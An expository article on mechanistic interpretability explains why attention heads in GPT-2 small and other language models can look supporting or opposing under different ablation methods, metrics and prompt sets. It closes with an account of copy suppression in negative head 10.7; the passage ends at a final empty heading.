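# Interpreting attention-head circuits whose heads have opposing effects under ablation

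## Attention heads, circuits and ablation

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) by passing vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithms trained networks run, and they often need to know which heads a behaviour depends on. They usually test this by ablation, which means replacing a head's output with an uninformative value, running the model again and measuring what changed.

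Such experiments often identify a small group of heads with opposing effects. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how a small language model, GPT-2 small, completes a sentence with the right one of two names. They measured how strongly the model favours the right name over the wrong one, and the average score was 3.56. When they ablated every head outside a group of 26, the score stayed within 0.46 of that. Ablating four of the 26 as well lowered the score to 0.24, while ablating two others of the 26 instead raised it to 4.07, above the whole model's score. It is not obvious whether those two heads belong to the same mechanism as the other 24, belong to a rival one, or just happen to be active on the same sentences.

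### How a head reads and writes

At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every head and MLP layer (a block of neurons that works on one position at a time) reads from the stream and adds its result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) splits the work of a head into two parts that can be studied separately.

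The query-key part determines where the head attends. The head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position and a key vector from the stream at each position up to and including it. The dot product of query and key gives each of those positions a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The output-value part determines what the head adds. The head multiplies the stream at each attended position by one matrix (W_V), averages the results using the attention weights, and multiplies the average by a second matrix (W_O). For position i, with A(i, j) as the weight on position j and x(j) as the stream there:

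output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j)

The query-key part of an attention head does not constrain what the output-value part does with the token it receives, so a head can attend to the right word and still write a vector that makes that word less likely.

An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. Code usually concatenates the results of all the heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and summing. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after this multiplication. By then every slice mixed the outputs of all the heads, so the ablation did not remove any single head.

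After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix, which yields one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. A higher logit means a higher probability. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. A normalisation step rescales the stream first, so this arithmetic is only approximate. A head's direct contribution to the logit gap between a right and a wrong token is the dot product of its output with the right token's unembedding vector minus the wrong token's. This dot product can be negative, and training doesn't have to make it positive.

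Heads also affect one another, because a later head computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that already contains the outputs of earlier heads. An early head may therefore contribute almost nothing to the logits directly but still have a large effect on them by changing where a later head attends.

### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object and John the subject. They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the indirect object minus that of the subject. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object.

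A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the 26 heads carry out roughly this procedure, and sort the heads into seven classes. In the usual notation, 9.6 means layer 9, head 6, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Function in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
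| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" onto the token after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
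| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and write against them |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Move names mainly when the name movers are ablated |

Removing the four S-inhibition heads nearly abolished the behaviour, and removing the two negative name movers strengthened it.

Some of these class names apply to heads in more than one task. A recurring role is a function or attention pattern that researchers find in heads across tasks, inputs or models, and the induction head is the best-known case. An induction head completes repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A occurs again, the head attends to that B and raises its logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines the role by this attention pattern and this effect on the logit, both measured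 on repeated sequences of random tokens.

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again, which is a good test of the heads' roles because the text contains no names or grammar. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the induction pattern. Head 0.10 did not show its role on this test, and it seems to attend to duplicates mainly when they are names. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 had blurred attention patterns even on the original sentences, so Wang and colleagues call them "fuzzy" induction heads.

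*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) extends the comparison across models by listing the five heads that best match the induction pattern in each of GPT-2, GPT-2-medium, GPT-2-large and GPT-Neo-125M. Any ranking has a top five, so a head's place on the list doesn't show how well it matches the pattern. The GPT-2 list includes 5.5 and 6.9, as expected, but also 5.1, 7.2 and 7.10, which are not among the circuit's 26 heads. So a head can have a recurring role without belonging to the circuit for a particular task, even when other heads with that role do belong to it.

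### Ablation, patching and circuits

Ablation can replace a head's output with several kinds of uninformative value. Zero ablation sets the output to zero, while mean ablation sets it to the head's average output over a reference set of inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They took their averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated. An ablated head therefore still supplies information common to these sentences, such as the presence of a name, but not which name it is or that one name occurs twice.

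Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its saved output from a run on another. The two prompts differ in a known way, and the result shows which components carry that difference. Patching can insert information as well as remove it. When Wang and colleagues gave the four S-inhibition heads the outputs they produce on a sentence in which the two names' roles were swapped, the full model's logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so it favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

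An ordinary patch affects everything downstream, whereas path patching confines the effect to chosen routes. Wang and colleagues change one head, hold all the others at their original values, and pass the change only to a selected receiver before continuing the run. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the experiment measures the head's direct effect on the output, which they define to include routes through MLP layers. The total effect also includes the resulting changes in later heads. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 directly raise the logit difference, while 10.7 and 11.10 lower it. The S-inhibition heads stood out only when Wang and colleagues changed the receiver to the name movers' queries.

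That kind of result supplies the edges in a circuit. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that is responsible for some behaviour. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, defines it as a set of nodes and edges in that graph. By either definition, a list of important heads is not yet a circuit, because it has no edges. Whether a proposed subgraph is responsible for the behaviour has to be tested separately, and Wang and colleagues proposed tests of faithfulness, completeness and minimality for this purpose.

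A circuit is sparse if it uses a small part of the model, but the fraction it uses depends on the unit being counted. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the circuit's 26 heads are 18% of the total. The circuit includes each head only at the token position where it performs its function, so it contains 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is small by current standards, with 124 million parameters, but it remains the reference case mostly because so much about it is already known. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) checked six circuit-finding algorithms on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small because it is the most replicated task in that literature and its circuit is described head by head. GPT-2 small was also the only scale at which all six algorithms fitted comfortably. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu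 (2026) studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, then also tested their account on the GPT-2 small circuit.

GPT-2 small's size also makes exhaustive experiments possible. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, patched all 16,384 subsets of the model's 14 most influential heads on 2,048 pairs of prompts. Three heads were enough to carry the answer over from one prompt to another. That is far fewer than 26, but a patched head's output includes the contributions of earlier heads, so three is not a count of the heads that compute the answer. In five models with the same architecture, which differ from one another only in their training seed, two heads were enough. All six models solve the task at least 98.9% of the time. GPT-2 small has been measured very thoroughly, but these results give no reason to expect the same heads, or even the same number of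 heads, in another model.

### The sign of an effect

The ablation effect of a head is the measured quantity in the intact model minus the same quantity after ablation. A positive effect means the head was supporting the behaviour, and a negative effect means it was opposing it. Ahmad and colleagues use the same sign convention. Wang and colleagues plot the change that follows an intervention, so a supporting head appears as a drop in their figures.

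Suppose, to take invented numbers, that three heads and everything else contribute to a logit difference as follows:

head P (+2.0) + head Q (+1.5) + head R (−0.8) + the rest (+0.5) = 3.2

Zeroing P lowers the value from 3.2 to 1.2, an effect of +2.0. Zeroing R raises it from 3.2 to 4.0, an effect of −0.8. R is an opposing head, but the model still gets the answer right by a wide margin with R in place, so a negative effect doesn't necessarily mean that anything has gone wrong.

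Now suppose R is in a later layer than P and reads P's output, so that R's contribution shrinks to −0.2 when P is zeroed. Zeroing P then leaves 1.5 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.8. P's direct effect is still +2.0, but its total effect is +1.4, because R had been cancelling 0.6 of what P added.

### What a mixed result leaves open

The sign of a head's effect depends on the metric, the set of inputs and the ablation method. In the example, R contributes −0.8 to the logit difference, so zero ablation gives it an effect of −0.8. If R's average contribution over the reference inputs were −1.0, mean ablation would lower the logit difference from 3.2 to 3.0 and give R an effect of +0.2, even though the head and the sentence are the same.

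Removing heads one at a time gives a full account only if removing one head doesn't change what the others contribute. Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers from their circuit in sequence. The logit difference fell from 2.62 to 2.26 without 9.9, and to 1.91 without 10.0 as well. Removing 9.6 too then raised it to 2.11, although path patching had identified 9.6 as a head that supports the right answer. The starting value is lower than the figure of about 3.1 that their main text implies for the same circuit, so the changes between steps are safer to rely on than the absolute values.

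The signs alone cannot show whether the set is one circuit. Two heads can both have positive effects without exchanging any information, because each adds something useful to the sum. P and R have opposite signs but are closely connected. Wang and colleagues counted the negative name movers as part of their circuit after finding that these heads share the properties of the name movers except for the direction in which they write.

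## What the sign of an ablation effect depends on

The statement that a head opposes the right answer is incomplete until it names the replacement value, the metric, the prompts, and whether later components could react to the change. With all four written out, the ablation effect of a head h is:

effect(h; r, m, D, π) = average over x in D of [ m(intact model, x) − m(model with h set to r along π, x) ]

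Here r is the replacement value, m is the metric, D is the set of prompts, and π is the set of routes along which the replacement reaches the rest of the model. π contains only the route to the output for a direct effect and every route for a total effect. The order of subtraction assumes that a higher m is better. Researchers who measure a loss reverse the order, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) does, so that a positive number still means the ablation did damage.

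### The replacement value

Zero and mean ablation can give opposite signs for a supporting head, just as they did for the opposing head R. For example, a hypothetical head might add 0.6 to the logit difference on every task prompt and 1.0 on average over the reference prompts. Its effect is +0.6 under zero ablation and 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4 under mean ablation. Both measurements are correct, because the head raises the logit difference compared with adding nothing but lowers it compared with its average output on the reference prompts.

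Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, describe the difference by splitting a head's output on prompt x into an average μ and a deviation δ(x). Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The consequence for the sign is easy to work out if the head's output reaches the metric linearly, which is roughly true of direct effects on logits. Let w(x) be the direction in the residual stream that raises the metric on prompt x. Then:

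mean-ablation effect = average of w(x) · δ(x)

zero-ablation effect = average of w(x) · δ(x) + average of w(x) · μ

The two effects differ by the head's constant contribution. They have opposite signs when the constant and variable parts have opposite signs and the constant part is larger in magnitude. In the invented case, the constant part is +1.0 and the variable part is −0.4.

The formula also shows that mean ablation can miss a head's contribution. If the reference prompts are the task prompts themselves and w is the same on all of them, the deviations average to zero, so the average mean-ablation effect is zero however much the head contributes. This isn't a problem on the indirect object task, because the correct name, and therefore w, changes from prompt to prompt. A positive average effect there shows that the head's output favours whichever name is correct.

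In a small experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, an independent researcher found that zero ablation and mean ablation of the same head can have opposite effects. The experiment used a sparse autoencoder, which represents the residual stream as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. One feature at layer 12 became active when a token occurred for the second time, and the researcher ablated the layer's heads one by one to see which of them contributed to it. Zeroing head 3's output lowered the feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the output with its mean raised the activation by 7%. For head 0, zeroing lowered the activation by 19% and using the mean raised it by 4%. For head 6, both methods lowered the activation of a different feature by about 30%.

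The researcher blamed zero ablation because head outputs were never exactly zero in training. That may be part of the reason, but the formula suggests a simpler one. The researcher computed the mean from the same prompts used to measure the feature, and all of them contained a repeated token. If head 3 signals repetition, the mean included that signal and mean ablation preserved it. So the 7% doesn't show that head 3 is irrelevant to the feature. The experiment tested one layer of one model on artificial prompts, with no other replacement values, and its effect sizes come from a single run.

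At least three other ablation methods are in common use or have been proposed. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt drawn at random. Counterfactual ablation uses its output on a matched prompt, which on the indirect object task is the same sentence with different, unrepeated names. Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson propose, uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

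Li and Janson argue for it by distinguishing two ways that ablation can do damage. Deletion removes information that later components needed. Spoofing inserts wrong information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in a state that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the component contributes. They illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, at a loss of about 0.69. If the component instead carries its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

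Optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as any constant replacement can. No replacement chosen independently of the prompt does less damage on average, because the loss under a random replacement is an average of the losses under fixed values, and the best fixed value does at least as well as that average. Li and Janson compared the methods on all 144 heads and 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small, on the indirect object task. The gap in this table is the distance between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's.

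| Ablation | Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero vector | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | Average over task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Output on a random task prompt | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | Output on the same sentence with other names | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
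| Optimal | Constant with the smallest gap | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, using a better constant than zero would avoid about nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation. Zero ablation also ranks the components quite differently from counterfactual ablation. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing dominates the older measurements. They concede that a well-chosen constant might also activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, in which case the optimal gap would understate a component's importance.

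These gaps have no sign, so the table shows that estimates of a component's importance differ, but not whether the component helps. If the invented head's output is the same on every task prompt, a constant reproduces it exactly, so its gap under optimal ablation is zero. The head is then supporting under zero ablation, opposing under mean ablation and dispensable under optimal ablation.

Park and colleagues had to choose between zero and mean ablation when they disabled heads that become active in a model's circuits after training for step-by-step reasoning, and tested the model on mathematics and science benchmarks. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate a larger one's reasoning, they mean-ablated either five of these heads or five heads from the original model's circuits. The score on AMC, a set of competition problems, fell from about 60 to about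 50 in both cases. They judged that mean ablation did not separate the two groups well, so they used zero ablation in the main experiments.

The pilot is weak evidence against mean ablation, because the two groups may matter equally. Zero ablation did separate them on AMC, but in the unexpected direction. The score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads. The two experiments started from different scores and may have disabled different numbers of heads, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the ablation method. No group's effect changed sign in either experiment. Park and colleagues have a better argument, which is that a suitable average is hard to define when prompts differ in length, subject and stage of reasoning. They claim only that a large drop under zero ablation shows that a group is necessary, in the sense that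 the model does worse when the group is completely off.

Another of their results does contain a reversal. Qwen3-8B can answer with or without explicit reasoning, and Park and colleagues intervened on heads that appear only in its circuits for answering without it. Zeroing such heads raised the score on AIME'24, a harder competition, from 30.0 to 36.6, whereas halving their outputs lowered it to 20.0. Zeroing therefore makes these heads appear to oppose correct answers, while halving makes them appear to support correct answers. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so the changes are about two more correct answers and three fewer, which could easily be due to chance.

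### The metric

Suppose that "Mary" is the right answer with a logit of 14.0, that "John" has 11.0 and "the" has 14.5, and that every other token is too unlikely to matter. A head contributes −1.0 to the logit of "Mary", −2.5 to that of "John" and nothing to that of "the". Zeroing the head raises "Mary" to 15.0 and "John" to 13.5. The effect then depends on the metric as follows:

| Metric | Intact | Head zeroed | Effect | The head counts as |
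|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | 14.0 | 15.0 | −1.0 | opposing |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "John" | 3.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | supporting |
| Logit difference, "Mary" minus "the" | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.0 | opposing |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.37 | 0.55 | −0.18 | opposing |
| Accuracy, "Mary" above "John" | 1 | 1 | 0 | neither |
| Accuracy, "Mary" above all tokens | 0 | 1 | −1 | opposing |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.19 | no sign | neither |

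The head lowers the logits of both names but lowers "John" more, so it widens the gap between them. It is a supporting head if the question is how the model chooses between the two names, but an opposing head if the question is whether the model will output "Mary", because it keeps "Mary" below "the". The logit difference changes sign depending on which wrong token is used, so anyone reporting a logit difference has to name that token.

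Accuracy changes only when one token overtakes another, so an ablation can have a large effect on the logits without changing accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is even less directly related to the logits, because a model may write thousands of tokens before it reaches an answer, and ablation changes the head's output at each of them. A negative effect on a benchmark therefore doesn't imply that the head directly lowers the logits of correct answers.

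KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. Li and Janson use it to compare the ablated model with the intact one, so every head that affects the output gets a positive gap, whether it helps or hurts performance. They chose this deliberately, because a search for the components that maximise task performance would leave out heads that lower it, even though those heads also shape the model's predictions. Comparing the model's output with the correct labels would restore the sign, since ablation can improve performance, but it would favour circuits that omit those heads. KL divergence is therefore a reasonable way to detect an opposing head, but it can't show that the head is opposing.

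A change in KL divergence can be positive or negative when a patching experiment starts from a corrupted run. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) run the model on a corrupted prompt, restore one head's output from the clean prompt, and measure how much closer this brings the model's output to its output on the clean prompt. A negative result means that restoring the head moved the output further away. This often coincides with a lower probability for the correct answer, but the two quantities are different.

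Zhang and Nanda also found a case in which an opposing head is not detectable by probability. They corrupted the indirect object prompts by changing the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, and tracked the probability of the original answer, "Mary". They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over heads, which for an opposing head meant a drop of about 0.027. But the probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was only 0.03 on average, so no head could lower it by much more than that. Restoring the negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, just under the threshold. Both 11.10 and the other negative name mover, 10.7, were detectable by logit difference, which has no such floor. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and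 neither head was detectable by probability.

### The prompts

A head can have large effects on individual prompts but an average effect of zero. For example, a hypothetical head that always writes towards the first name in the sentence might add 1.5 to the logit difference in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and subtract 1.5 if the sentence begins "When John and Mary". Its average effect under zero ablation is zero on a set with equal numbers of both orders. It is a supporting head on a set with only the first order, and an opposing head on a set with only the second.

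The standard deviation of the effects across prompts reveals such a head, because here it is 1.5 instead of 0. Comparing the two word orders would then show what the sign depends on. Averaging the absolute values would also show that the head matters, but it would discard the sign.

Park and colleagues found that the sign of the effect can differ between benchmarks. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME'24 score from 40.0 to 53.3 but lowered the AMC score from 81.9 to 78.3. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning on school-level word problems and identified heads that became active. Halving the outputs of those heads in the model from before this training lowered AIME'24 from 13.3 to 3.3 but raised AMC from 38.5 to 42.1 and MATH from 56 to 63.

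They describe this as a trade-off, with heads that help on one benchmark and hurt on another. The MATH result makes that interpretation less certain, because multiplying the same heads' outputs by 1.3 also raised the score, from 56 to 60. If the heads simply hurt performance on MATH, strengthening them should have lowered the score. Either the effect is not monotonic in the strength of the heads, or differences of a few points on these benchmarks are within the noise.

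Patching experiments also require choosing a corrupted prompt, and this choice can affect which heads they detect. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", they detected at most one of the three name movers, whichever metric they used. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, they detected all three with nearly every combination of method and metric. They explain that each kind of corruption tests for different information. Changing the first "John" and "Mary" alters which names are available for the name movers to copy.

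A badly chosen corruption can give a head's effect the wrong sign. Zhang and Nanda found a negative effect for head 0.10, a duplicate token head that helps with the task, when they corrupted the second "John" by adding random noise to its embedding. The effect was large enough to detect with either probability or KL divergence, but it was absent when they replaced the name with another name. Head 0.10 is in layer 0, so it reads the noisy embedding directly, and it lost most of its usual attention to the first "John". The negative sign probably reflects how the head behaves on an input unlike anything in training, so it is weak evidence about the head's role on normal sentences.

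### Direct and total effects

Suppose an early head lowers the logit difference by 0.3 through what it writes to the output, but also helps a later head find the right name, which raises the later head's contribution by 1.2. The early head's direct effect is −0.3, but its total effect is −0.3 + 1.2 = +0.9, so the model does worse without it.

Li and Janson define the two kinds of intervention on a graph in which each head and each MLP layer is a node. Replacing the value on all of a node's outgoing edges is the same as replacing the node's output. This graph has 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small because each head reads earlier outputs separately for its queries, keys and values.

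The strictest definition of direct effect on this graph includes only the single edge from a head to the output. Wang and colleagues used a broader definition that also includes paths through MLP layers. An MLP layer can reverse a contribution, so a head's direct effect might be negative under one definition and positive under the other.

### Which choices researchers recommend

For a controlled task with two candidate answers, Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting prompts by swapping in similar tokens and measuring the logit difference. Swapping in similar tokens keeps the prompts close to the kind of text the model was trained on. The logit difference is unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally, which may be active on the task but doesn't help the model choose between them. They advise against measuring probability because it can miss opposing heads, and they suggest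 varying which token to corrupt.

Li and Janson agree that a matched prompt is the best of the older replacements when one exists, but they object that often none does. "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more token than "Paris is a city in the country of", so from the fourth word on, each position in one sentence lines up with a different word in the other. Inserting a head's output from one sentence into the other then introduces errors unrelated to the word "not". They recommend optimal ablation partly because it doesn't need such pairs.

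The sharpest disagreement is over zero ablation. Li and Janson treat any damage beyond the optimal gap as an artefact of the replacement. Zhang and Nanda are also wary of interventions, including ablations, that put a model into states it never met in training. Park and colleagues accept the problem because they want to know what happens to benchmark scores when a group of heads is completely off. Zero ablation answers that legitimate question, but it is weaker evidence of what the heads do in normal operation, since some of the damage may come from the abnormal state.

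The choice between KL divergence and logit difference is less disputed. Zhang and Nanda consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits, and Li and Janson use it for that purpose. Researchers need a signed metric to decide whether a head supports or opposes an answer, and logit difference is the obvious one for a choice between two tokens.

None of these studies settles which replacement gives the most reliable sign. Li and Janson compared unsigned gaps. Zhang and Nanda restored clean outputs in corrupted runs, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. They left the opposite direction, which is closer to ablation, to later work. When zero and mean ablation disagree about a head, it is probably most informative to report both results, along with the head's average contribution on the task prompts and on the reference prompts. In the invented case, those averages, 0.6 and 1.0, fully explain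 the disagreement.

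## Heads that write against the expected answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small are the best-studied opposing heads. Wang and colleagues found them in the same path-patching experiment that identified the name movers. That experiment measures direct effects, so the rise in the logit difference when they patched 10.7 or 11.10 comes from what these heads write, not from changes in other attention heads.

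Like the name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names. Wang and colleagues calculated the logits that a head would write if it attended only to a given name. They took the residual stream at the name's position after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the head's output-value matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name's logit is among the five highest. It was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head. For 10.7 and 11.10, they reversed the sign of the output-value matrix, so that the score measures how often the name's logit is among the five lowest. This negative copy score was 98%, against 12% for an average head.

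The weights of these heads therefore make them write against whichever name they attend to, whether or not it is correct. They lower the logit difference because they attend mainly to "Mary", the correct name. Wang and colleagues did not establish why they do so or why training would produce such heads, though they speculated that the heads help the model hedge, so that its loss is lower when it is wrong.

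### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, explained the attention by studying 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training text. They call 10.7 a negative head, meaning a head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens, and they argue that it does so in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
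2. The head detects this prediction at "and" and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that points away from the unembedding vector of "love", which lowers its logit. The correct word, "war", becomes more likely as a result.

The same steps explain head 10.7's behavior on the indirect object task. The name movers predict "Mary", which occurs earlier in the sentence, so 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, though not by enough to change the model's answer. This requires no information about grammar or which name is the indirect object. When the name movers are ablated, 10.7 has less to suppress, which makes copy suppression one source of self-repair.

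McDougall and colleagues first checked the passages in which head 10.7 helps most. They measured help by the reduction in loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Half of the head's benefit came from the 5% of predictions it affected most, and they took a sample from these. They used the logit lens to see what the model was predicting before the head acted. This method multiplies an intermediate residual stream by the unembedding matrix as if it were the final one. They counted a case as copy suppression if the repeated token was among the ten most likely predictions at the head's input, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. In the sample, 80% of cases met all three conditions. In one passage about Adobe users who chose easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the model was about to repeat "Adobe"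 where the text continued with "passwords".

That figure covers only the cases where the head is most useful, so McDougall and colleagues also examined its weights, which apply to any text.

### Evidence from the head's weights

To see how the head changes the logits when it attends to a token, McDougall and colleagues calculated the following matrix, which covers the whole vocabulary at once:

W_U · W_OV · MLP0(W_E)

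Here W_E contains all token embeddings, MLP0 is the first MLP layer, W_OV is the head's output-value matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. They used the output of the first MLP layer because GPT-2 small seems to read a token's identity mainly from there. Deleting the original embedding from the residual stream just after that layer slightly lowered the model's loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

Each column of the matrix lists the logits that the head adds when it attends to one token, and the diagonal entry is the effect on that same token. The diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. The result largely holds on real text. When the head gave more than 10% of its attention to a token in OpenWebText, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

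Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "the". In other cases, the head suppresses a related token more strongly than the attended token itself. For example, attending to "prisons" can suppress "prison". In 42% of cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was related to it by spelling, plural form or word root. McDougall and colleagues suggest that the head suppresses a group of related tokens instead of a single one.

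For the query-key part they used a similar matrix:

W_U · W_QK · MLP0(W_E)

Each row shows how strongly the head would attend to every possible token if the residual stream at the current position contained only the prediction of one token. If the head attends to the token the model is predicting, the diagonal entry should be the largest in its row. This was true for 95.72% of tokens.

GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that attended to earlier copies of the current token might also produce large diagonal entries. To check this, McDougall and colleagues built the queries from the first MLP layer's output for a token instead of from its unembedding vector, which made the match much weaker for 10.7. A duplicate token head such as 3.0 instead matches better when the queries represent the current token. This supports the claim that 10.7 responds to a prediction.

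Real queries contain more than one prediction, though. On the indirect object task, McDougall and colleagues split the name movers' contribution to 10.7's queries into a part parallel to the unembedding vector of the right name and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part accounted for slightly more of 10.7's preference for the right name than the parallel part did, but they don't know what it represents.

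### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's behaviour depends on copy suppression by removing everything else. The head's output is made up of vectors, one from each token it attends to. They kept only the vectors from the 5% of tokens in the context that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From each vector they kept, they retained only the part that lowers the logit of the token it came from. In the "All's fair" example, the head could still lower the logit of "love" but could do almost nothing else.

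They then compared the result with mean ablation of the head's whole direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA is the average KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and its predictions under this copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA). D_MA is the same average under mean ablation. For example, if D_MA were 0.100 and D_CSPA were 0.0231, the formula would give 76.9%, the figure McDougall and colleagues obtained on OpenWebText. They obtained 88.1% on the 1% of predictions that mean ablation damaged most.

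The restriction on attention is weak, because the head keeps its original attention weights on the tokens that pass the filter. An earlier preprint, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues' *Copy Suppression* (2023), describes a stricter test that recalculates the head's attention to each token using only the part of the query that predicts that token. This preserved 25% of the effect. Allowing for related tokens and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised the figure to 61%.

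| What the head keeps | Measure | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Only suppression of the tokens it attends to | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Only vectors from strongly predicted tokens | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions together | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions together | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions together | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention based only on each token's own prediction | KL divergence | 25% |
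| The same, with related tokens and fitted adjustments | KL divergence | 61% |

The 82% net figure and the 45% absolute figure come from the same ablation. McDougall and colleagues calculated the first by averaging the signed changes in loss, so that errors in opposite directions cancel, and the second by ignoring the signs. They attribute the low absolute figure to the many predictions on which the head isn't very useful, and to changes in the logits of unlikely tokens. Those changes affect the loss when one of the unlikely tokens turns out to be right, but they barely affect KL divergence.

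There may also be a purely mathematical reason for the gap. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits, while the absolute change in loss grows in direct proportion to it. If 23.1% of the divergence remains, the typical error in the logits is still about 48% of what mean ablation causes (√0.231 ≈ 0.48), so the ablation should preserve about 52% of the head's effect on the loss. The observed 45% is not far below this. The 76.9% figure therefore describes KL divergence and doesn't mean that 76.9% of what the head writes is copy suppression.

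The percentage also omits the head's indirect effects. These seem to be small, since ablating the direct path raised the loss by 0.0102 and ablating the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. More seriously, a high score isn't unique to negative heads. When McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to the other heads in layers 9 to 11, many kept more than half of their effect, although 10.7 had the highest score. The weight matrices are better evidence of what distinguishes 10.7. The account also doesn't predict exactly when the head will suppress a copied token, or by how much.

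### How an opposing head can lower the loss

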